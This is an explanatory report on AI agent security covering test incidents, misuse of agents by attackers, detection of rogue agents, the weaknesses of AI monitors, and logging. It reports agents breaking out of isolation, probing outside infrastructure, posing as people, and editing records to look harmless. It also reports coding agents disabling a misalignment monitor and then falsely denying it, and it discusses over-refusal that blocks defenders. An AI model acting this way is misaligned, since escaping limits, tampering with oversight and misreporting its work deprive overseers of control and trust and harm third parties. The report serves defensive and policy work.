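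OpenAI's case is the hardest to blame on a faulty test, because the agents worked around the controls meant to isolate them and nobody had left internet access open by mistake. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". It found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. Anthropic looked for a similar cause in its own training but found no definite one.

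On balance, most of the agents had access to real systems because of how they were set up, but what they did with that access is explained by the models' behaviour. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, and that is probably right. That does not excuse the incidents under the October definition, which counts an agent's use of a human mistake as a control incident. For Google and Meta, there is too little public evidence to say how much the models' behaviour contributed.

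The evidence for misalignment also has limits. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. AISI did see some concealment. When someone challenged the agent with the invented identities, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But AISI cannot yet tell when its agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

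### From tests to ordinary use

None of these tests measured how often an agent in ordinary use would exceed its limits. The models worked under very different conditions from, for example, a purchasing agent that compares offers for office chairs. They had orders to attack something, lacked their usual safeguards and often faced tasks they could not solve. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

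The rates depend heavily on what the testers counted. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. An operator whose agent regularly meets tasks it cannot complete within its limits therefore learns little from an average over all tasks.

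Safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI found that the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic calculated that the filters against cyberattacks in one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. Another set of filters, which checks the actions of its coding agent, would have blocked two of the three. However, these filters check for dangerous actions, so they may miss an agent that turns off updates or cancels someone's place in a gym class without doing anything that looks like an attack.

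A system can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in the real world. But ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may also change their behaviour to do well in an evaluation, which would make them look safer than they are.

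Nobody has a reliable count of the incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. They are guessing about activity that nobody was monitoring. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million records of tests and training and found no further case as severe as the four already identified. This is fairly good evidence about Anthropic, but weak evidence about other companies.

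Incidents in tests have continued since. In October the AI Incident Database listed a case from the company Trajectory Labs, where agents being tested had been given an impossible task. The agents probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI and posed as employees to ask for information. Epoch AI reported that the agents had not reached any private data.

Both AISI and Anthropic doubted that their findings applied to ordinary use. AISI saw "no clear indication" of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely where nobody had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The gym booking is a small counterexample, because the user had asked for nothing resembling an attack and the agent still exploited a flaw in someone else's system and took away a stranger's place. It is only one case, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

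Many of the agents misbehaved when they had no permitted way to finish, and operators can act on this finding without waiting for better figures. An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task before it attacked anyone. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is impossible. A company can similarly let its purchasing agent return an order as "not possible" without counting that as a failure.

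## Misuse by insiders and outside attackers

Criminals and government spies order agents to break into real companies, and an agent that carries out such an order may be working perfectly. Nobody gave such orders to the agents in the 2026 tests. Employees can also misuse an agent, and they often need little skill because their employer has already given it access.

### Attacks on a system and attacks with one

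When an attacker hijacks a company's purchasing agent, the company is both the agent's operator and the victim. But an attacker can also operate an agent directly and use it to break into a hospital, which may not own any AI. The hospital can't retrain the attacker's agent or limit its permissions, so it can only protect its own network, much as it would against a human intruder.

Agencies write for different readers. ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote their May guide for organisations that build and run agents. The FBI and CISA address their warnings about AI-driven intrusions to anyone with a network to defend. NIST has drafted advice for AI model developers, who decide who may use their models. The October practices on control incidents, by NIST, NSA and CISA, cover only actions that a system takes without instruction, so they exclude misuse.

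Some cases fall within the scope of more than one of these documents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Russian-speaking attackers who hijacked an AI vendor's testing system, took the vendor's keys to several AI services and used them to run further attacks. The vendor needed the advice in the May guide, while the later victims needed the kind the FBI gives. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, brings some of this together by covering both the security risks of AI systems and the opportunities AI offers defenders.

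### The patching agent

The May guide describes an insider who needs no hacking skills to get a patching agent to delete the firewall logs. This employee, who is outside the privileged IT group, adds the deletion to a request for a security patch. The agent does both because the company has given it broad permission to write to the file systems of company devices. Firewall logs record which connections the firewall allowed or blocked, and deleting them can hide a break-in or a theft of data.

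The agent worked as designed, but it became a confused deputy because nobody had built a check on whether this employee was allowed to order the deletion. The table assumes that any employee may ask for an approved patch.

| Request | Agent has the right | Requester has the right | Without a check on the requester | With a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee asks for an approved patch | Yes | Yes | Installed | Installed |
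| Employee asks for deletion of the firewall logs | Yes | No | Deleted | Refused |
| Malicious administrator asks for deletion of the firewall logs | Yes | Yes | Deleted | Deleted |

A more capable model wouldn't reliably catch a malicious request to delete old logs, because deleting them is routine maintenance and the wording of the request doesn't reveal the motive. Narrower permissions would help, since an agent that installs patches has little need to delete firewall logs.

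The malicious administrator is harder to guard against. The company could require a second person's approval, or keep a copy of the logs where neither the administrator nor the agent can change it. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about outside attackers, recommends keeping such a copy on a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering.

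### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, alerted the authorities and told affected organisations "as appropriate".

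Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. The AI therefore accounted for 86% to 99% of the time in that example, although people's share of the decisions was much larger than their share of the time. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity but did not publish the calculation, so it is hard to know what the percentage measures.

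Security specialists doubted the figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic left out the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could have used to check its account or search their own systems. It acknowledged that Claude's errors were an obstacle to full automation. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

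Later evidence makes the general picture more credible but doesn't settle the percentage. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had begun working the same way. In one intrusion, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, though people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only attacks that use its own models. However, the FBI and CISA have since reported AI-driven intrusions from their own investigations.

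### The warnings of November and December 2026

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) warned about an open-source program that directs AI agents through an intrusion. ARTEX's developer released it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. Attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

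Attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI also wrote that an attack on a backup service had given access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a version six days later that mentions only attempted sign-ins, so the claim that the attack gave access is unsafe to rely on.

The FBI widened its warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It said that since at least October, attackers had used AI in campaigns against organisations worldwide, across several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not say which US agencies the attackers had targeted, identify any culprits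 or announce any arrests.

By November, CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Neither agency has published a count, so the warnings do not show what share of all intrusions involves AI.

### Faster containment

According to CISA, attackers who use these tools rely on the same techniques and weaknesses as before, but work faster and against more targets. Most of its advice is therefore familiar: installing security updates promptly, limiting permissions and connecting fewer systems to the internet. Speed matters more for containment, which means stopping intruders from getting further, for example by revoking a credential or disconnecting a computer.

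CISA wants organisations to decide who may take containment steps, approve and test those steps, and rehearse the whole response before an intrusion occurs. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, also highlights this advance authorisation. Suppose an intruder needs three hours to reach a company's critical systems, and the company notices after one. If finding a manager who can authorise disconnecting a server takes another two and a half hours, the decision comes half an hour too late. An employee who already had that authority would have almost two hours to act.

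The FBI goes further and recommends automating core steps, such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems, and having staff review them afterwards. This saves more time but makes false alarms more disruptive. A monitor that checks 10,000 accounts a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them will lock out ten legitimate users daily. That may be tolerable for office accounts but not for a hospital's medication system. Organisations could sensibly automate the steps that are easy to reverse and leave the others to the people CISA wants them to name.

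The FBI also advises organisations to:

- first fix the weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems, rather than work down a general severity list, because AI-driven attacks quickly combine several small faults;
- replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that cover only a specific task;
- require human approval before any internal system that reads untrusted outside material makes payments, modifies records or changes settings;
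- test their own networks automatically, since occasional tests by people measure resistance only to attackers working at human speed.

*US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that on 1 December FBI Director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, a six-step programme whose aims include making intrusions easier to report.

### What NIST asks of model developers

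A developer may be able to keep attackers from using its model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, contains voluntary guidelines for doing so. They cover deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models, such as for cyberattacks or weapons development, but not accidents. Their seven objectives mostly concern assessing dangerous capabilities, controlling access and watching for abuse.

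The assessment begins before training. Developers list who might misuse the model, which tasks those people would have to complete and what harm could follow. They then estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to that from existing tools. If an attacker has a 10% chance of success with existing tools and a 12% chance with the model, the model adds two percentage points. Developers can start with cheap automated tests and move to more realistic ones if the results are worrying or unclear. The institute wants testers to get the best performance they can from the model, because a determined attacker would do the same.

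Developers must guard against both unauthorised access, such as theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and unauthorised use, when someone with legitimate access breaks the rules. The institute recommends preventing theft through ordinary information security and protection against the developer's own staff. For the riskiest models, it suggests logging employees' use and requiring several employees to access the model together. Developers can limit unauthorised use by training models to refuse harmful requests, blocking suspicious requests, and reserving risky features for lower-risk users. They can also release a model in stages, since they are unlikely to be able to withdraw it after publishing its weights.

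A developer can make its own model harder to misuse, but that may not stop an attack. ARTEX, for example, has no model of its own and works with models from many companies. The FBI reports that Chinese models are the most common in the attacker-controlled installations that researchers have analysed.

After release, developers are supposed to screen use automatically, have people check suspicious cases, and share verified incidents with other developers and incident databases. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign by monitoring its own service. Stolen keys make such monitoring harder because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. In spring 2026, according to Anthropic, a hacktivist ran attacks on European political organisations for a month entirely on stolen keys.

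The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and notes that few methods exist for testing them under real conditions. It does not promise that developers who follow all its advice will prevent misuse.

AI 800-1 still appears to be a draft. The institute published this second version in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* gives its status as "processing consultation". NIST also has a draft on a narrower part of the problem, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using AI, so it is closely related to marginal risk.

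### Safeguards that hinder defenders

Security staff testing their own network often ask a model for the same help an attacker would. If the model refuses these requests, staff will find it harder to follow the FBI's advice on automated testing, while attackers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gives a similar reason for continuing to release capable models, saying that the abilities attackers misuse are also crucial for defence. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the 2025 campaign.

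Even an accurate filter can block many defenders. Suppose one in 1,000 security-related requests is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. It will block about 53 legitimate requests for every malicious one it blocks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts that safeguards can limit researchers' access and reduce users' privacy.

Vetted access can reduce this burden. The developer checks who the users are and what they do, then gives approved users a model with fewer safeguards. The institute suggests this for outside safety researchers, and also suggests releasing a model to cybersecurity professionals before the general public. If vetted users in the example send 90% of the legitimate requests and are exempt from the filter, the filter blocks only about five legitimate requests for every malicious one. Vetting also gives the developer evidence from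 outside the conversation, which helps because a model can't reliably check a user's stated purpose from the text alone. The attackers in the 2025 campaign had misled Claude about the purpose of their work.

Limiting a model to vetted users makes those users a target for attackers. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Attackers who stole an AI vendor's keys tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. Small charities and local councils also need to test their networks, but may find it harder than a security company to show that they qualify for access.

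A developer that vets an organisation has not vetted every request its employees will make. An insider like the one who asked for the firewall logs to be removed could use an approved account for an attack. The developer therefore has to monitor approved accounts, and the employer has to control which employees may use them and for what.

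## Detecting rogue and unauthorised systems

An operator can restrict and monitor only the agents it knows about, so it first has to find any unapproved systems. It can do this by comparing a list of approved agents with what is running. It is harder to notice when an approved system starts to misbehave, because that system is on the list, has valid credentials and works properly most of the time.

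### Comparing the registry with what is running

Detection starts with an inventory of agents. A company can look for them among the programs on its servers, the keys and tokens its systems have issued, the outside software that staff have connected to their mailboxes, and the network traffic to AI providers. It needs several of these sources because each misses some agents. For example, an agent that runs on a supplier's servers and connects to a staff mailbox does not appear among the company's own programs, but the mail system has a record of its access token.

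Someone then decides which agents may stay, and these go into the trusted registry. A useful entry lists the agent's owner, task, keys and review date. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want the registry to tie each identity to an authorised role, so that the purchasing agent's entry covers orders but not personnel files.

The company has to compare the registry with the scan results agent by agent, not just by total. If the registry lists 40 agents and a scan finds 43 running, six of the 43 may be unlisted, with three of the listed agents not running. The company has to find out who owns the six and then approve them or shut them down. If the three are no longer in use, it should remove their entries and revoke their keys, because its systems would still trust anyone who found those keys.

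If a company scans for agents missing from its registry once every 30 days, an unauthorised agent that starts at a random moment will run for 15 days on average before it is found. Refusing access is faster, because a payment system that looks up every key in the registry blocks an unlisted agent at its first request. The scans are still necessary because some systems do not check the registry, and an agent using an employee's own account looks like that employee to every system.

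Scans are also likely to miss agents created by other agents, since a sub-agent that exists for two minutes will rarely be running when a scan takes place. The software that creates it can register it automatically, with its parent's name and an expiry time, and other systems can refuse unregistered sub-agents.

An attacker might also replace an approved agent's program but keep the agent's identity. The agencies recommend countering this with cryptographic attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected code. Typically, a protected chip computes and signs a hash of the program, and another system compares it with the approved hash. Attestation does not detect a hijacking by email, because the email changes what the agent reads but not its code.

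These methods work only if the company controls the systems an agent tries to use. An airport cannot issue keys to passing drones, so it relies on separate identification rules.

### How common unknown agents are

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing, found that 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents in their systems. In the previous 12 months, 65% had experienced an agent-related incident. The reported consequences included data exposure (61%), disruption to operations (43%) and financial losses (35%).

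These figures come from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, a company that sells protection for agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Cloud Security Alliance analysed the data. Online surveys seldom use random samples, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more likely to answer, so the error on the 82% could be larger than the roughly four percentage points expected for a random sample of this size. The respondents are also individuals rather than companies, so a large company could be counted more than once.

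The survey also seems to show overconfidence. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents said they had strong visibility into their agents, while 82% had discovered unknown agents. Those figures add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must be in both groups. But a company that searches carefully will discover more unknown agents, so some of these respondents may have had good reason for their confidence.

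Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), published five days earlier, gives a lower figure for incidents. In it, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, another seller of AI security, commissioned this survey. The 18-point gap in reported incidents may come partly from the wording, since an "AI agent-related incident" can be milder than a "security incident".

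Neither survey counted agents. Scans of a random sample of company networks, using a single definition of an agent, would be much better evidence. The surveys do support the conclusion that many security staff have found agents they did not know about, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

Organisations with few security staff may know the least about what they are running. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos told senators that many small and midsize US utilities lack the people, money and visibility to monitor their networks effectively, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

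### Telling agents from people on the web

A public website has no registry of its visitors. A shop may welcome a customer's purchasing agent but want to limit a program that copies its whole price list. It may also need to know whether a person is present before it accepts a contract.

The simplest evidence of what is visiting a website is the user-agent field, a line of text normally included in each web request that names the software making it. If the field names an agent accurately, the website can apply its rules for that agent. The name alone isn't proof, because the sender writes it. Some operators therefore publish the network addresses their agents use, so that websites can check the name against the address. This doesn't work for an agent running on a customer's own computer, because it shares the customer's address.

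A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for such signatures, HTTP Message Signatures. The agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent's software uses the matching private key to sign chosen parts of each request, such as the website's name and the time. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the operator's private key and that nobody has altered the signed parts. The signature can also include an expiry time, which limits how long a copied request will work.

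The signature identifies an agent's operator but not the purpose of its visit, and a hijacked agent still signs its requests. A missing signature does not show that the visitor is a person, because many agents do not sign. Signatures are therefore good for admitting known agents but much less useful for recognising other agents.

Websites can judge unsigned visits by signs such as how quickly the visitor moves between pages, how the mouse moves and what kind of browser is in use. Detection software combines these signs into a score, and the website chooses the score at which it blocks a visitor or asks for more proof. A stricter threshold stops more agents but also more people, including some who behave unusually because they use screen readers or navigate by keyboard.

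The accuracy of software that detects agents is easy to misread. Suppose 2% of a website's 100,000 visits come from agents, and the software blocks 90% of the agents and 1% of the people. It blocks 1,800 agents and 980 people, so more than a third of the blocked visitors are people. Its overall accuracy is 98.8%, but admitting everybody would score 98%. A website owner needs to know both error rates and which agents the tester used. A tester can only measure errors on visitors already known to be agents or people, and the website's real visitors will include agents that were not in the test.

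### What to watch in an approved agent

An agent's operator can see far more of it than a website can. Practice 3 of the October 2026 document on control incidents is to monitor for unexpected activity. For the purchasing agent, the most useful things to monitor are its tool calls, changes to its permissions and its network traffic.

A tool call specifies the tool an agent is trying to use and the details of the request, such as a payee and an amount. Software between the model and the tool can check the call before it takes effect, and hold a payment to anyone not on the supplier list. This check doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend flagging differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does. If an agent reports that it compared three offers but its tool calls show that it opened only one, somebody should review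 the order.

Permission changes are rare for most agents, so a person can review every one. The agencies also advise regular audits, because an agent can accumulate permissions through small changes that each seemed reasonable. Comparing its permissions with last month's may show only one harmless addition, so auditors also need a comparison with the agent's original role to see all the additions since then.

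NIST and its partners advise operators to give an agent a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, and to send all its traffic through a monitored gateway, so that the traffic is easier to watch. If the purchasing agent needs 12 suppliers' websites, the gateway blocks any other address, and the attempt to reach one serves as a warning. Encryption usually hides the traffic's content, but operators can still see its destination and volume at the gateway. The agencies also want agents to communicate with each other only through intended channels. In OpenAI's incident, agents left each other messages on an internal service, which a gateway that monitored only outside traffic could have missed.

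When an agent uses an outside tool, the tool may send emails or call other services itself, and the operator sees only the agent's original request. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that tools can fall outside the monitoring boundary in this way. For sensitive work, the operator may need the tool supplier's records or a different tool.

A monitor can apply fixed rules or compare the agent with its own past behaviour. Rules work well for limits that someone can write down in advance, such as the largest permitted payment. A behavioural baseline can detect problems nobody anticipated. If the purchasing agent makes about 200 tool calls a day, and the number rarely varies by more than 40, a day with 500 calls is worth checking, although the cause may be harmless, such as a large order of Christmas gifts. Baselines are weak against someone who uses a trusted identity for ordinary-looking actions,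 and the agencies say that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may detect nothing until there is a confirmed anomaly.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are rogue, whether or not an attacker caused the behaviour. A monitor that flags 95% of the rogue sessions and 1% of the ordinary ones would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

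It correctly flags 95 rogue sessions and misses five. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 ordinary sessions, or 9,999. The chance that any given alert is real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%,

or about one in 106. If a person needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 840 hours.

Suppose that a second check, with the same error rates, examines only the flagged sessions. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it keeps about 90 of the 95 real alerts and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Nearly half the remaining alerts are real, and people can review them all in about 16 hours. But the company now misses ten rogue sessions instead of five.

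A second check is most useful when it is independent of the first, because two checks that look at the same evidence in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain, many more than if the checks were independent.

| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Rogue sessions missed |
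|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5 |
| One check, with false alarms cut to 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 5 |
| Two checks with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| Two checks, half the false alarms shared | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 10 |

A company can also monitor fewer sessions. Suppose the agent can make payments or change permissions in 50,000 of them, and these include 80 of the 100 rogue sessions. Monitoring only this group produces 76 real alerts and about 500 false ones, so 13% of alerts are real. The company misses 24 rogue sessions, but in 20 of them the agent could do less damage.

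The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. In a stress test where one session in five is rogue, 96% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but for a buyer whose agents rarely misbehave, only about 1% of alerts would be real.

The meaning of the 1% also matters. If it is the false-alarm rate per action, and an ordinary session has 100 actions with independent errors, the monitor will flag about 63% of ordinary sessions.

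Some alerts can be handled by software before a person reviews them. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that unusual patterns should trigger alerts or pauses, and that software should automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. With about 10,000 false alarms, the automatic response has to be mild and easy to reverse, such as holding a payment for an hour.

### AI models as monitors

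Companies increasingly use a second AI model to read what an agent does and flag anything suspicious. Chris Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, testified about the summer's incidents to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. METR published his written evidence as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). According to Johnson, Painter told Congress that leading AI companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

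METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident shows how much text investigators can face. Semafor reports that METR's staff had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with as much text as 10,000 typical novels, plus more than 70,000 messages and files. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 working years to read the transcripts alone. METR had six days on site and used AI to do the reading, with $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

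METR found that the AI analysts sometimes took on the perspective of the agents they were investigating and described those agents' conduct too charitably. One failed to say clearly that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, because a misbehaving agent's transcript often includes the agent's own justification. METR's staff noticed the problem, which suggests that people should still check some of the analysts' work.

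A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may share that agent's blind spots. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), written for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn say that monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents used inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. Using another company's model may help, though models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes.

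Monitors may also lose some of the evidence they rely on. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was only partly English and that people could not fully understand. Liu quotes him as saying that training other models to interpret it would be "a very brittle solution". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

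This argument is strong against relying on a model's reasoning alone, but weaker against monitoring tool calls and network traffic. A payment order, for example, must specify a payee and an amount in a form the bank can process, whatever reasoning produced it.

Johnson writes that cybersecurity and AI experts favour a combination of people, technical controls and AI. Johnson also writes that the October document cautions against using only AI to monitor AI, but the quoted passage is about testing. In it, NIST and its partners advise operators to have both people and AI systems test their controls before relying on them, and to leave AI out of the testing if its actions could harm critical systems. METR's experience better supports a combination. AI can read everything, fixed rules can block actions that are never acceptable, and people can decide the serious cases and check samples of the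 rest.

Random sampling, however, is unlikely to find rare events. In the example with one check, five rogue sessions remain among about 990,000 that the monitor did not flag. A person who reads 1,000 of these at random has about a 0.5% chance of finding at least one. Sampling can therefore reveal a monitor that misses things constantly, but it cannot show whether a monitor misses 5% or 20% of rare events.

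### Validating and securing the monitor

Practice 4 of the October document is to validate and secure the monitors themselves. Because real examples of misbehaviour are scarce, developers usually validate a monitor with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of an agent causing harm. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) describes a test in which the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the attacks were generated.

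At the two ends of that range, the company would miss none of the 100 rogue sessions above or 23 of them. It would hardly notice the difference in its daily work. With one check, it would receive about 10,099 alerts in the better case and 10,076 in the worse one, nearly all of them false alarms from ordinary sessions. A developer that publishes a single miss rate should therefore explain how it made the test cases, and preferably give the worst result from several methods. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks resemble the harm agents would do in real use. False alarms are easier to measure, since almost any sample of real sessions consists of ordinary ones.

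Coverage also matters, because even a monitor with a high detection rate misses rogue sessions it doesn't watch. If a monitor catches 95% of the rogue sessions it watches but watches only 80% of all sessions, the company will catch about 76% of rogue sessions, assuming they are equally common among monitored and unmonitored sessions. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that developers back up six claims about their monitoring, including that it covers every internal use of agents, that it would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors can be trusted.

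They want independent evaluators to work inside the company and test such claims. Apollo has an interest in this because it has announced a pilot of such an evaluation with OpenAI, but early results support the idea. On 22 October, METR reported that its own pilot had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

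Agents also must not be able to tamper with the monitors that watch them. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two internal incidents at OpenAI involving coding agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having removed a monitor.

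Restricting agents' permissions is a safer remedy than writing clearer instructions, though clearer instructions might have prevented these incidents. An agent that edits a company's code does not need the right to change the monitor's settings or decide who receives its alerts. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs, and using several independent monitors that check agents' reports against system records. The false denial is a good reason to check reports this way, since anyone who had only asked the agent would have believed that the monitor was still running.

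The operator also needs to know when a monitor has stopped working, because a disabled monitor and an uneventful day both produce no alerts. The operator can send a harmless test event through the system every hour, such as a marked payment request to a nonexistent payee, and confirm that the alert reaches the security team. If an agent or an engineer has switched the monitor off, the team will find out within about an hour.

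## Logs, disclosure and tracing responsibility

When a monitor raises an alarm or a supplier complains about a missing payment, the operator has to find out who or what caused the problem. The cause affects what to repair and who pays for the damage. Finding it depends mostly on records the operator chose to keep before anything went wrong.

### Why causes are hard to trace

An engineer can usually reproduce an error in ordinary payment software by rerunning the program on the same data, but an AI agent may not repeat its mistake. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding text or outside data may have changed. If a model makes a certain mistake in 5% of runs, an investigator who repeats the request 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing it, and might wrongly rule out the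 model as the cause.

Agents also delegate work to other agents, and the operator does not always see these handovers. For example, a purchasing agent may start a sub-agent to compare prices, which starts another to read a supplier's catalogue. These sub-agents may no longer exist once the job is done, in which case the investigator has only the records they left elsewhere.

An operator that logs everything may collect more text than anyone can read. Many agents resend the whole job history to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the job takes 100 steps, a log of every full input will contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million tokens. Logging only the new text takes 200,000 tokens and loses nothing, unless the agent shortens its history along the way. The log must then include the shortened version too. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging for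 this reason. They also want a unified log of all exchanges between agents, because records are hard to piece together when each component keeps its own.

### A wrong payment, step by step

The agencies illustrate accountability risk with a wrong payment that planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly approve. Suppose a clerk asks such a system to pay invoice 4471 from a paper supplier. The planning agent divides the work, the retrieval agent looks up the amount and the bank account, and the execution agent orders the payment. The company pays €8,400 into an account ending in 902 instead of the supplier's account, which ends in 318.

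To trace the error, an investigator needs a record like this from each agent, with the same job number on all three:

| | Planning agent | Retrieval agent | Execution agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Planner 2 | Retriever 7 | Payer 1 |
| Requester | Clerk in accounts | Planner 2, for the clerk | Planner 2, for the clerk |
| Authority | Handle invoices up to €10,000 | Read invoices and the supplier register | Pay up to €10,000 |
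| Inputs | "Pay invoice 4471"; later, the retriever's answer | Invoice (account 902); register (account 318) | €8,400; account 902 |
| Tool call | Assign tasks to Retriever 7 and Payer 1 | Open the invoice and the register | Send payment order to the bank |
| Result | Account 902 passed on unchanged | €8,400; account 902 | Bank accepts the order |
| Time | 10:02:05 to 10:02:30 | 10:02:09 | 10:02:31 |

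The investigator starts with the bank statement and works backwards. The execution agent's log contains the matching order and shows that the account number came from the planning agent. The planning agent's log shows that the clerk gave no account number and that the retrieval agent supplied 902. The retrieval agent had opened both the invoice and the register, which had different numbers, and returned the one from the invoice.

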